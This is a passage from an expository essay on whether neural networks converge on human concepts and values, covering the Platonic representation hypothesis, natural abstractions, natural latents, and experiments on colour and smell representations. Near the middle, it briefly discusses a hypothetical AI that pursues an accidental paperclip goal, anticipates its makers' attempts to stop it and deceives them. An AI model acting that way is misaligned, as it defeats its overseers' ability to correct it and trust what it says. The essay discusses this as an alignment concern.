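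They propose three pressures that could produce this trend. The first comes from having many tasks. A network that only has to tell cats from trucks could rely on fur, wheels or whiskers. If it also has to count legs, judge distances and recognise breeds, far fewer representations will work. The second comes from size. If there is a best representation, a large network is more likely to reach it, whereas small networks end up with different approximations. The third is a bias toward simplicity. A very large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find the simple ones, which narrows the choice further.

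Not all of this is the kind of explanation Williams required. The pressure from many tasks partly is, since the world determines which representations can serve them all. The bias towards simplicity is a property of the networks, and two networks that share it could agree for that reason alone. Huh and colleagues suggest that the fundamental laws of nature are simple too, in which case the bias would lead towards the truth, but this gives no assurance about judgements of cruelty. They also acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, and that the available hardware favours certain designs. Either factor could produce agreement regardless of what the world is like.

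The choice of tasks also matters. Huh and colleagues claim convergence only for systems that perform well on many tasks, because a specialised system may do better with a shortcut. Even a system that performs many tasks would be under no pressure to represent cruelty unless some of those tasks required it.

### What an ideal learner converges on

Huh and colleagues also give a five-step mathematical argument, which assumes an idealised world and a training method called **contrastive learning**. In this method, a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs put together at random.

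1. The world is a sequence of separate events. Each network receives observations of them, as pictures, words or something else. Observation is one-to-one and deterministic, so that each event always produces the same observation and no two events produce the same one.
2. The network sees a pair of observations, *a* and *b*, and must judge whether the pair is genuine (the two occurred close together) or random. Its score for the pair is the inner product of its representations of *a* and *b*.
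3. The best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is genuine. If a fraction *p* of the pairs are genuine, those odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by P(*a*, *b*)/(P(*a*) × P(*b*)). Here P(*a*, *b*) is how often the two occur together, and P(*a*) × P(*b*) is how often they would do so by chance.
4. The logarithm of the second factor is the **pointwise mutual information**, or PMI, of *a* and *b*. The first factor is the same for every pair. So in an ideal network the inner product of two representations equals their PMI plus a constant.
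5. Because observation is one-to-one, pictures of events occur together exactly as often as words for the same events. The PMI is therefore the same for both, and an ideal picture network and an ideal word network end up with the same similarities, apart from the constant.

Suppose that dogs make up 10% of observations and leads 5%. By chance, dogs and leads would form 0.5% of pairs. If they form 2%, they occur together four times as often as expected, so their PMI is ln 4, or about 1.4. If teapots are as common as leads but dogs and teapots form only 0.1% of pairs, the PMI of dogs and teapots is about −1.6. The ideal network therefore places dogs nearer to leads than to teapots, whether it learned from photographs or words.

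The assumptions are strong. The network must have enough data and find the best solution, and the world must be smooth enough for inner products to reproduce the PMI exactly. The condition that Huh and colleagues prove sufficient for this rules out different events that occur together more often than chance, such as the dog and the lead. They call the condition somewhat strict and say that convergence does not need exact reproduction. They also assume that observation is one-to-one, which is plainly false of ordinary data. One of their reviewers pointed out that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

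But according to the result, ideal learners would converge on how often events occur together in what they observe. Huh and colleagues say that an "event" can be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. A kick, a bystander's wince and the word "cruel" can all be events.

Suppose two networks learn from an archive of village films that shows no human reactions. They may agree that kicks go with yelps, but nothing in their data corresponds to disapproval. If the archive includes the bystanders, both networks can learn that kicks go with winces and with the word "cruel". If it comes from a town that loves bear-baiting, they will learn that bear-baiting goes with cheers. The mathematics applies equally to all three archives, and it gives no reason to prefer the winces to the cheers. Similarly, Huh and colleagues expect that as networks improve, they will exaggerate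 the biases in their data less but reproduce them more accurately.

The films without reactions also break the one-to-one assumption, since a refusal of chocolate that hurts a child's feelings may look just like one that doesn't. For such cases Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker hypothesis, that a network with less information can match a better-informed one only as far as the information they share allows. In a preliminary test, they found that language models matched vision models better when the captions were more detailed. A more detailed caption could mention the child's feelings, but only if somebody had noticed them. Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree about whether a system that has to predict people would acquire their concepts anyway.

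### What later tests leave standing

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Many measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities at once give higher scores to networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers, even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which raises the scores of networks with more layers. Since better networks are usually larger, the scores would rise with ability even without convergence.

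To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that pictures no longer matched their descriptions, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling could produce. They applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one widely used global measure, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure that counts shared nearest neighbours.

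So the finding still holds on the main measure that Huh and colleagues used. With ten neighbours among 1,023 other items, two unrelated sets of representations would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance, though picking the best layers raises this somewhat. A score of 0.16 is low but well above that. Gröger and colleagues say their results refine the hypothesis rather than refute it. In their version, networks' representations are becoming more alike in which items are close together, but not in the overall arrangement of items.

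In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute the second half of this. They note that the neighbour measure ignores exact distances while the global measures depend on them, so the two kinds of measure differ in more than scale. They therefore built a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each network, it joins all the items using the links with the shortest total length, then counts how many links two networks share. By this measure, convergence is global as well as local.

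The scores fell when You and colleagues also required the distances to agree. Some fall was inevitable because the test was stricter, but more importantly, the tendency for more capable networks to agree more closely also weakened. Networks seem to be converging on which things belong together, and much less on how far apart they are. That is enough to group kittens with cats, but it helps less with a concept such as "cruel", for which two scenes may be close neighbours and still need opposite verdicts.

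It is also unclear what the networks' representations represent. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the methods used to support the hypothesis cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If part of a network responds to cats and also to small dogs at dusk, correlations alone do not settle whether it represents cats and is sometimes wrong, or represents "cat or small dog at dusk" and is never wrong. The same problem arises for a representation that responds to cruel scenes, which might represent cruelty or only what the people in the data would call cruel.

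### Data made by and for human beings

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that networks share structure but deny that this structure represents the fundamental structure of reality. Their simplest counterexample is "dragon". An English network places the word near "serpent" and "monster", and a Portuguese network places "dragão" near "serpente" and "monstro". The networks agree although there are no dragons. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the networks have learned about stories and pictures of dragons, which are real, but then the agreement is about something people made.

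Ramidi and Scharp make a similar point about value. Some philosophers think that "good" and "ought" do not describe the world. Many who think they do, especially naturalists such as Boyd, think goodness depends on more basic facts. On either view, networks could agree about "good" without having found anything fundamental. This objection does not affect Boyd's theory, since he never claimed that goodness was fundamental.

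Their own explanation is that words, pictures and recordings all reflect which things occur together in human experience. People have also shaped the instruments that make the pictures and recordings. Ordinary photographs record only the light people can see, with wavelengths between about 380 and 780 nanometres. Compression discards details that people do not notice, and most photographers hold the camera at about eye level. Sound engineers choose recording rates to suit human ears. Ramidi and Scharp ask whether an intelligence from another planet, with other senses and another environment, would arrive at a structure anything like ours, and nobody knows the answer. They suggest training networks on a simulated world whose true structure the researchers have set, and comparing networks with recordings from the brains of other primates.

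Their argument weakens the inference from agreement to the world, but it also gives a reason to expect agreement with human beings. A camera that stores three numbers for red, green and blue discards most of the differences between surfaces that look the same to people. A network trained on its pictures therefore starts with part of the human concept of red, without being told how anything looks. Cameras give a network no such start on "cruel", because they record no signal of disapproval. A network can learn what people disapprove of only from their faces, their words and their choice of what to film.

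## Predicting the world and predicting people

An AI system that has to predict what happens on Earth has to predict people, because people cause so much of it. Some alignment researchers think this will give a capable system a good model of what people value, whether or not anyone tries to teach it this. Others expect the system to form concepts of its own, especially where human feelings are involved. Wentworth is the best-known advocate of the first position, though he has narrowed it since 2020, and Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the second.

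### The things people value

When Wentworth suggested in 2020 that human values might be a natural abstraction, he also raised the obvious objection. Human values are a jumble of heuristics that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, so it would be odd if they matched a natural category. He answered that a tree's cells and chemistry are also an untidy product of evolution, yet the concept "tree" summarises what you can learn from one tree about another on a distant hill. He thought the concept "human" works the same way, and that its summary includes human values.

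Wentworth now says that the essay blurred the distinction between human values and their inputs, and that nearly everyone he has talked to about it missed the point. He is fairly confident that the *inputs* are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He is agnostic about whether the values themselves are, because they vary much more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. He explained that the 70% chance he gave in 2020 was for the claim about inputs, and he later raised it to at least 85%.

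Suppose two neighbours quarrel over whether to cut down an old oak. A machine that had learned the concepts of oaks, shade and money from photographs and price lists could follow what the quarrel was about. But it could not tell that one neighbour would give up a sunny garden to keep the tree, or what he would say if the tree were diseased. So if Wentworth is right only about the inputs, an AI system could have concepts for nearly everything people care about without knowing how much they care, or whether they are for it or against it.

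He does think that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole. But he grants that even these two may be natural only in a world populated mainly by human minds.

### When two minds must share a concept

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee two minds can translate each other's concepts. This is difficult because two minds can make exactly the same predictions using quite different concepts.

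Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probability of every combination of two observations. Each agent explains the observations with a **latent variable**, a quantity the agent infers but does not observe. Once you know the latent's value, learning one observation must give you no further information about the other, a condition they call mediation. When you roll a loaded die many times, for example, each roll helps you predict the next only because it is evidence of how the die is loaded.

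Some latents are also redundant, meaning you can work them out from either observation alone. A latent that is both mediating and redundant is a **natural latent**. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. You can work it out from a sample taken anywhere in the container, and once you know it, examining the molecules in one sample doesn't help you predict those in a distant one.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if Alice's is natural.

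1. Everything that connects the two observations goes through Bob's latent, because it mediates between them.
2. If Alice's latent is redundant, she can work it out from either observation, so it is something the two observations share.
3. Bob's latent must therefore contain enough information to fix Alice's.
4. Conversely, Bob could use the first observation itself as his latent, or the second, since each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's guarantee has to hold in both cases, so she must be able to recover her latent from either observation, and that is redundancy.

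The result survives small errors. If Alice's latent is nearly natural, Bob's nearly determines it.

Suppose Alice is a person, Bob is a machine, and the observations are two villagers' reactions to the same act. If the villagers always agree about cruelty, a wince from either shows that the village counts the act as cruel. Once we know that, how hard one villager winces may not help predict how hard the other does. If so, "what this village calls cruel" is a natural latent, and any machine that predicts both reactions as well as Alice does, and can account for the connection between them, has information that settles what the village calls cruel. But if the village is divided over bear-baiting, one villager's wince is a poor guide to the other's, and the guarantee weakens. If the observations are instead silent films of the acts with no onlookers, the theorem may guarantee that Alice and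 Bob share a concept of kicking, but it doesn't guarantee that they share a concept of cruelty.

The theorem also shows only that Bob's latent determines Alice's, not that anyone could easily calculate one from the other. Because Bob may use an observation as his latent, his "concept" of cruelty could be a complete recording of one villager's face. Wentworth's imagined simulation of every molecule in a group of people has the same problem, since it contains their values but nobody could point to them. Natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem assumes that the agents can agree on how to divide the world into separate observations.

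### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky contrasts electrons with human values and places concepts related to action somewhere between them. He calls human values **reflective** because the boundary of the concept depends partly on the thinker's own workings. He says most people don't notice when a concept depends on them like this because they project its boundary onto their surroundings.

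Yudkowsky's comment is milder than his published claim in 2022 that the contents of a language model were very likely "incredibly alien". A reader pointed out the contrast but could not tell whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind.

Reflective concepts are close to what philosophers call response-dependent ones, but Yudkowsky has in mind the responses of whoever is using the concept. If an AI sorted things by what appealed to *it*, we would have no reason to expect its list to match ours. But a human word can be defined by human responses no matter who uses it, as it is on the rigidified theories. An AI that never makes an effort could still learn which textbooks people find easy.

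Another participant similarly argued that a biologist can describe what an animal species values without sharing those values. Someone who met intelligent aliens could in principle learn to predict what they found easy to understand, or what they considered ethical, without examining his own mind at all. The reply was that much of what people want concerns their own inner lives, such as being happy and having some control over their futures. By contrast, a robot built to minimise blue in the universe needs to think about itself only if it is partly blue. The reply is true, but it shows only that a learner would need to know a lot of psychology.

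It can also be hard to tell which concepts are reflective. One reader gave "easy to understand" and "appealing" as examples, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective. Another reader objected to "marriage", because after a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may say that two people were never married, while their friends say that of course they were.

### What a predictor of people needs

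Human behaviour, like human values, depends on what goes on inside people. A reply to Yudkowsky on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argued from this that an efficient model of anything closely tied to human behaviour should represent people's values fairly explicitly. For example, predicting a city's traffic takes much less computation if the model assumes that drivers want to get home than if it tracks their neurons. The same reply suggested, less confidently, that the model would also represent how people's values are likely to develop, since it is useful to have some idea of what a young cousin will care about when she is older.

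A sceptic answered that what people pursue is often very different from what they say they value, and took this as a sign that talk of "human values" is incoherent. The defender thought a good predictor would represent both, because even ideals that people never live up to affect what they say and do next. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps a teacher predict her pupils' mistakes.

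This is a fair answer about prediction, but it gives a developer several representations to choose from. A system might separately represent what a man does, what he says he values, and what his church would say. If the developers train it on people's statements about their values, the representation of what people say will fit the data best, and the system may use that one. Readers raised this objection to Wentworth's 2020 essay, and it is a version of his own worry that a system might learn to satisfy whatever process collected the data.

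The right representation could be of a person's values or of goodness, which Wentworth (2025) distinguishes in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*. He says a person's values are, roughly, whatever produces a feeling of "yumminess" or yearning when the person imagines it. His own include a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of minds. He describes goodness as the collection of messages people pass around about what others should value, such as not stealing and respecting one's elders. The two can conflict, as they do for a gay man whose society tells him it is wrong to be attracted to men.

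Wentworth's account is close to Lewis's theory, since both explain values by how we respond to things we imagine. (They differ about the smoker, whose craving might count as a value for Wentworth but not for Lewis.) So the researcher most associated with natural abstraction now has something like a response-dependent account of values. A system that learned mainly from published text would also be exposed to a lot of what Wentworth calls goodness, but only to indirect signs of what makes people yearn.

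One reader said he values helping sick friends, although he finds the thought of driving over with their groceries merely annoying. Another asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals but whose parents taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth replied that the sadist would have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping his friends. But he said that in a world where nearly everyone enjoyed torturing animals, people should, by their own values, torture a lot of them. Blackburn would say that the people in that world had deteriorated. Wentworth thinks people resist his conclusion mainly because they want their own values to be universally correct.

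In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell discuss in what sense a person's values exist. They imagine a television showing an unfamiliar, computer-generated object that exists nowhere else. A viewer can still find a scratch on the object and predict that it will be there when the object turns round again. On their view, a person's values are like the object, and the reward signals in the person's brain are like the screen. The values are real to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly explains the signals. Wentworth and Lorell admit that the signals might not fit together in this way, in which case the person's values would not exist.

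A reader doubted that reward was the right thing to explain. When salt-starved rats start to find salt rewarding, it seems more natural to say that they always valued a balanced body than that their values changed. The reply was that this description is fine if it explains the reward signals more compactly. Either way, the evidence about a creature's values comes from inside the creature, but a machine without access to a person's brain would have to work from what the person says and does.

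### Any mind, or any mind that studies people

The claim that human values are a natural abstraction can mean that any capable mind would form the concept, whatever it studied, or only that any capable mind that studied human beings would form it. Spheres and the outline of a human body illustrate the difference. Minds almost anywhere would come across spheres, because planets, bubbles and raindrops are roughly spherical. An alien is very unlikely to think of the outline of a human body on its own, but it would find the shape worth remembering if it dealt with people every day.

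Wentworth's rough test for a natural abstraction is whether people can usually tell what someone means by it from a few examples, without a definition. He thinks "human values" passes and is less sure about "evolutionary fitness". A critic argued that a concept formed to predict things, such as "tree", ought to be available to any good predictor, whereas a concept that grew out of a creature's rewards may make sense only to creatures with the same rewards. If that is right, people grasp "human values" quickly because their brains are alike, and their success is little evidence that a machine would grasp it too.

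Wentworth answered that he had claimed that people's *idea* of human values is a good summary of the values people really have, not that evolution gave us values that mirror some pattern in our environment. A mind would have a use for that summary only if it studied people.

The values a mind arrived at would also depend on which people it studied. A mind that studied only animals or only medieval peasants would not arrive at modern human values. Each stage of history seems to produce values that nobody could have worked out from the stage before. For example, nobody could have worked out from rocks and air that animals would fear predators, or from that fear that people would love opera.

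The convergence argument starts from agreement about objects, so it requires the claim that any mind would form the concept. The weaker claim, that any mind that studies people would form it, is compatible with the objection that a system learns concepts of value by learning how people respond. Most of what Wentworth now defends is of the weaker kind, so the remaining disagreement is about how much a system would have to learn from people. That amount can be calculated in a simple enough case.

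### Sixteen biscuits

A tin contains sixteen biscuits. Each is round or not, iced or not, nutty or not, and dark or not, and every combination occurs once. People like eight of them.

Two learners have studied the biscuits but have never met a person. They have converged completely on how similar any two biscuits are, since each counts the features on which the biscuits differ, but neither knows which eight of the sixteen biscuits people like. There are 12,870 possible sets of eight, and nothing about the biscuits makes one set more likely to be right than another. To identify the right set, the learners need 13.65 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that rules out half of the possibilities. A more intelligent learner would need just as many, because these two already know everything about the biscuits.

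Now suppose that what people like depends on a single feature. They might like all the iced biscuits, or all those without icing, and similarly for the other three features. That leaves eight possibilities, and it takes only 3 bits to specify one of them.

A learner that knew this much could get its 3 bits by watching someone taste three biscuits. If she likes the one that is pale, square, plain and free of nuts, she must like biscuits that lack one particular feature. If she then dislikes one that is round and iced but otherwise the same, the feature is roundness or icing. If she likes a third biscuit that is round and nutty but not iced, the feature can't be roundness, so she likes biscuits without icing. The learner can now predict her verdict on the other thirteen.

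| What the learner already knows about people's taste | Possible sets | Bits still needed | Tastings needed, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65,536 | 16 | 16 |
| People like exactly eight biscuits | 12,870 | 13.65 | 15 |
| It depends on one feature, or on whether two features go together | 20 | 4.32 | 5 |
| It depends on one feature | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Everything in the left-hand column is knowledge about people. A learner with a bias towards simple rules might guess that liking depends on one feature, and might be right, but it would have no way to tell which one. Even if it knew the feature was icing, it would still need one more bit to tell whether people love icing or hate it.

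If "cruel" is shapeless, with nothing in common among cruel acts except their cruelty, then learning it is like learning an arbitrary set of eight biscuits. If human disapproval follows a few simple features, learning it is more like the case in the bottom row of the table. The real case is harder because scenes of village life have far more than four features and nobody tells the learner which ones matter. But the learner's data also usually contain more than the biscuits themselves, which makes learning easier. For example, photographs of a bakery at closing time would show which trays were empty, and a network could learn a lot from them about what people like, even if nobody intended to teach it that.

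Wentworth expects that if natural abstraction fails, human concepts could still be translated into an AI's own, but the translation would be very long, so developers would need great precision to get it into the system. He warns that if they got it slightly wrong, an AI that cared about keeping "humans" around might replace us with something that took fewer resources and met its definition of "human".

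### How much shared representations save

Shared representations make people's approval easier to learn if it is simple to state in terms of them. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested how much they help. They collected people's value judgements about actions described in text, and asked people and several language models how similar the actions were. Each simulated agent got a fixed set of similarities and learned only how to predict an action's value from them.

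At each of 1,000 steps, an agent chose one of ten actions drawn from a pool of fifty and received a reward based on human judgements of its choice. The more closely an agent's similarity judgements about actions matched people's, the faster it learned, the less often it chose actions that people had scored below 50, and the better it judged actions it had not yet tried. This held for ten aspects of value, including fairness and honesty.

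Their mathematical model shows why. In a simplified version, an agent has learned the scores of two actions and has to estimate the score of a third that is equally similar to both. Its estimate is the sum of the two scores, multiplied by the similarity of the new action to the old ones, and divided by one plus the similarity of the old ones to each other. Suppose people have scored stealing sweets at −2 and hiding someone's keys at −1, and the similarity between these two is 0.5. If an agent rates pocketing a friend's change as 0.6 similar to each, it estimates −1.2. If it rates the similarity as 0.1, it estimates −0.2 and may take the change. In the model, errors about how new actions resemble old ones do more damage than errors of the same size about how the old ones resemble each other.

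Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning values. Every agent in the experiment still learned from human judgements, so the result is about how many judgements a system needs, not whether it can do without them. A person asked how alike stealing sweets and cheating at cards are will probably notice that both are wrong. An agent with human-like similarities may therefore start with some information about human disapproval, which it got from people.

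### Knowing what people like, and caring

Suppose a learner has all the bits of information it needs to predict exactly which biscuits people like. Two bakers might both have this knowledge and give the same answers to any question about other people's tastes. One bakes for his colleagues and makes the eight kinds they like. The other wants to keep his biscuits for himself, so he makes the eight kinds that nobody else will touch.

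People have many concepts that play no part in their goals. Almost everyone knows what a star is, and nobody tries to maximise the number of stars. Biologists understand that natural selection favours having many surviving descendants, but many use contraception. So even if a system has learned an accurate concept of human values, that doesn't determine what it will do with the concept.

A commenter on Wentworth's 2020 essay made this point with an example. Suppose that training accidentally gives an AI the goal of making paperclips, and that the AI knows its makers wanted something else. It will still choose the plan that leads to more paperclips, and will use what it knows about its makers' wishes to predict whether they will try to stop it. A better model of human values could even make such a system more dangerous, since the system would be better at telling people what they want to hear.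 Wentworth himself thought his hopeful scenario was most likely to fail through deception, in the broad sense of systems that only appear to do what people want.

He had said much the same about "easy to understand", a concept that an AI might represent without using it the way people do. He thinks researchers might still be able to use such a concept for alignment, as long as they don't assume the AI cares about it.

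Some researchers are already trying to connect representations to behaviour. The survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* describes how Zou and colleagues (2023) found directions in models' representations related to honesty, then altered the representations to make the models behave more honestly. It suggests that giving models more human-like representations could at least be a first step toward interventions of this sort.

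Yudkowsky doubts that current methods of machine learning can reliably point an AI at any goal its makers choose, even if the goal translates well into the AI's concepts. He guesses that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about this. Wentworth replied that he does not expect ordinary training to achieve this either. One technique he hopes for is finding the part of a system that searches for plans and changing what it searches for. To point it at human values, researchers would first have to find where the system represents those values.

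## Experiments on neural networks with colour, smell and beauty

A readout learns from examples that people have judged, so it is useful to know how much a network learns before anyone supplies those judgements. Colour and smell are good test cases because they are the standard examples of secondary qualities, and so is beauty, because it is an evaluative concept.

People may contribute to such an experiment by taking the photographs and writing the labels that a network learns from, or by providing the ratings to which researchers fit a readout. Their responses may also serve only as a standard of comparison, once the network and any readout are fixed. A match between network and people is most informative in this last case, because neither the network nor the readout was fitted to the responses used in the comparison.

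### Where one colour ends and the next begins

Hue changes continuously from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, but people divide it into a handful of colours. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) looked for similar divisions in a network that had learned only to recognise objects. The network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by people, to sort pictures into 1,000 kinds of thing, and was not taught any colours.

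The method was adapted from an experiment on pigeons. The birds learned to match colours to a few samples, and the experimenters then showed them colours in between and noted where they switched from one sample to another. The birds switched in much the same places when the samples were different, which suggests that they already grouped the colours. The version for networks had four steps.

1. Remove the network's output layer, which names the object, and freeze everything else.
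2. Train a new output layer to sort images of a coloured word into between four and nine classes. The words in each class come from one narrow band of hues, and the bands are evenly spaced.
3. Show the network hues from all round the circle, and record where its answer changes from one class to the next.
4. Shift all the bands slightly and start again. De Vries and colleagues did this 150 times for each number of classes, which makes 900 training sessions.

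The borders mostly stayed in about seven places, whereas they would have moved with the bands if the network represented hue as a smooth circle. The measured border movements between sessions overlapped by 74% with those of a simulated network that had strict colour categories, and by 48% with those of a simulation that had none. Another method started from random sets of seven borders and repeatedly kept the sets that the network learned fastest. It produced nearly the same borders, except between green and turquoise.

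Ten people, including two of the study's authors, then did a similar task. On each trial they saw a colour and tapped whichever of seven coloured disks looked most like it, and the experimenters varied the hues of the disks. The borders between their colour categories fell largely where the network's did, with narrow categories between red and yellow and a broad one for green. It is not very surprising that people also seemed to have about seven colours, since they had seven disks to choose from, but the match between the borders is more impressive.

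Human colour judgements played no part in fixing the network's borders, so this is good evidence for the convergence argument. Even for a response-dependent concept such as red, a network that had never learned how things look to people placed the border roughly correctly.

The pictures alone do not explain this. When de Vries and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same images to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, its few stable borders did not form a human-like pattern. They conclude that learning to recognise objects helps to produce colour categories. If so, people and networks may share the borders because they face a similar task in the same world, which is the sort of explanation Huh and colleagues proposed. The comparison is imperfect, though, because distinguishing two kinds of scene is much easier than distinguishing a thousand kinds of object, and may require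 less colour information. De Vries and colleagues also found that the mixture of colours in ImageNet might account for some of the borders.

That mixture is partly a human product, since people chose what to photograph and which thousand kinds of thing to label. Aliens with ultraviolet vision and different interests would have assembled a different collection. De Vries and colleagues suggest collecting images from different cultures, training a network on each collection, and checking whether the network's borders match the local colour categories.

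Words may affect colour categories too. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue ("goluboj") and dark blue ("sinij"), where English has only "blue". In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues (2026) simulated twelve areas of the human brain and exposed the simulation to two shades of blue and two of green. They then taught one copy the Russian labels and another the English ones. The two blues came to produce similar activity in the English copy and distinct activity in the Russian copy, so learning labels had changed existing representations. The researchers decided beforehand how much the two blues should overlap, so the simulation demonstrates a possible mechanism but is not evidence of how alike the blues really are. Some studies of people found that Russian speakers are better at telling the two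 blues apart, but others failed to reproduce such effects consistently.

### How alike two colours look

Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, used a different test and got a much less encouraging result. They showed 100 people two blocks at a time, each made of two coloured tiles, and asked which block had the more similar tiles. They checked whether the tiles in that block also had the more similar representations in three networks. One had learned to recognise objects, as in de Vries's experiment. The second, a vision transformer, had a different design but had learned the same task. The third had learned to copy the style of paintings.

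They also tested a wavelet transform, a simple procedure that measures how much the colours in an image vary at different scales. It needs no training and describes each image with just 48 numbers.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each system agreed with the majority of people. Guessing would score 50%.

| System | All 200 comparisons | 96 made up entirely of disputed pairs | 104 with at least one undisputed pair |
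|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet transform | 71 | 67 | 77 |
| Style-copying network | 66 | 54 | 75 |
| Object-recognition network | 56.5 | 41 | 71 |
| Vision transformer | 46.5 | 38.5 | 54 |

A pair is "disputed" if the wavelet transform and the object-recognition network disagreed strongly about it. Nadler and colleagues deliberately made 140 of their 200 pairs disputed, so the overall scores exaggerate how often the two systems would differ on colours picked at random. On comparisons that included an undisputed pair, the network was only six points behind the wavelet transform. But when the two systems disagreed, people usually agreed with the wavelet transform. For example, the network represented light brown and purple as more alike than light green and light yellow, and people consistently said the opposite. The wavelet transform's lead over the style-copying network was small enough to be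 due to chance when measured against the majority answer, but not when measured against every individual answer.

The wavelet transform worked in a colour space that engineers had calibrated so that distances match the differences people see. Distances in that space predicted the majority's choices 73% of the time without wavelets. But the wavelets scored 69% in the ordinary red, green and blue format that the networks use, so the calibration accounts for little of their success.

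Both studies looked at the same sort of network at the same place, just before the output. The network could have human-like colour borders and yet judge colour similarity little better than chance because the two tests use the representation differently. A new output layer can pick out the few numbers that carry hue and ignore the others, whereas a similarity score uses all of them.

Suppose a network represents each tile with two numbers, one for hue and one for something that has little to do with colour.

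| Tile | Hue number | Other number |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 10 |
| Orange | 1 | 40 |
| Green | 6 | 12 |

An output layer that uses only the hue number can put a border at 3, with red and orange on one side and green on the other, as a person might. But when we measure the distance between tiles in the same network using both numbers, red is much closer to green (about 6) than to orange (about 30).

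The tests also used different colours. De Vries and colleagues varied the hue of vivid colours, while Nadler's tiles also varied in lightness, and every system did worst on very light or very dark tiles. But the main difference seems to be that finding a border requires only some usable information about hue, while a similarity score requires hue to be a large part of what the network represents. Training a network to recognise objects may do little to make hue such a large part, because a red car and a blue car are both cars.

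Researchers measure representational convergence by comparing similarities, as Nadler and colleagues did. Two networks' similarities might therefore match each other closely but differ from people's. A network's category borders might also match ours when its similarities do not, and a convergence score would not detect this.

### A map of smells

A molecule's smell is hard to predict from its structure, because a small change to the molecule can change the smell completely. In *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations*, Qian, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on about 5,000 molecules, each of which people had described with some of 138 odour labels. The 256 numbers that the network computes just before it predicts the labels form a representation they call the principal odour map.

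They then tested whether the human map helps predict how other animals respond to smells. They gathered existing data on smell receptor activity, nerve cell firing and behaviour in mosquitoes, fruit flies, mice and other species. For each dataset they fitted a new predictor, using either the map or generic chemical features as input. The map did as well as the generic features or better on nearly all the datasets, even for species whose ancestors split from ours some 500 million years ago. It had no consistent advantage on tasks unrelated to smell, such as predicting the side effects of drugs.

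Qian and colleagues think the explanation is metabolism, the chemical reactions that keep living things alive. Animals everywhere need to know whether fruit is ripe or meat is rotten, and they can tell by smell because odours come from these reactions. To test the idea, the team counted the reactions needed to turn one molecule into another. This number correlated at 0.93 with distance on the odour map, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for two measures of structural similarity. The map also placed molecules from the same essential oil closer together than expected from their structures. For example, two molecules in rose oil have very different structures but come from the same precursor in the plant.

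This result favours the idea that the groupings come from the world. Like the smell of rotten eggs, the smell of roses seems to have a natural basis, and other species respond to it too. A learner that studied the chemistry of living things might arrive at something like the odour map without learning from anyone who can smell. A direct test would be to train a network on metabolic reactions alone and measure how well a readout from it predicts human odour labels. Qian and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from human labels to metabolism.

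Their results also provide little evidence about whether animals like the same smells. One dataset recorded whether fruit flies in a T-shaped maze moved towards a smell or away from it. Qian and colleagues counted a compound as active if it strongly attracted or repelled the flies. A correct prediction therefore shows whether a smell strongly affects flies, but not whether it attracts or repels them. The map's coordinates were useful, but the predictor learned from the flies' responses how those coordinates related to activity.

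Mascart, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding olfactory perception in language*, compared several maps of smell that different researchers made with different kinds of network. They could often predict a molecule's position on one map from its position on another, with a correlation of 0.85 when they paired an open copy of the odour map with a map made from the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. This is representational convergence, but every map relies on human descriptions of smells, often from the same few catalogues, so the agreement could come from the people who wrote the descriptions.

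Mascart and colleagues also tested language models that turn sentences into representations. Before further training, these representations hardly distinguished two people's descriptions of the same substance from their descriptions of different ones. Given one description, the matching description was among the model's 20 closest candidates only 38% of the time. After training on pairs of descriptions of the same molecule, this rose to 64%. Apparently a model can learn a great deal of general English, including words for smells, without its representations giving much weight to how things smell.

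The researchers also sensibly expected a machine to agree with a person only as well as another person does, since people describe the same smell in different words. On one measure of shared wording, two people's descriptions of the same molecule scored 59 out of 100 on average. Descriptions that a language model wrote from another network's predicted labels scored 46 against a person's. The researchers' own specialised system came close to the human level.

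### Feeling and beauty

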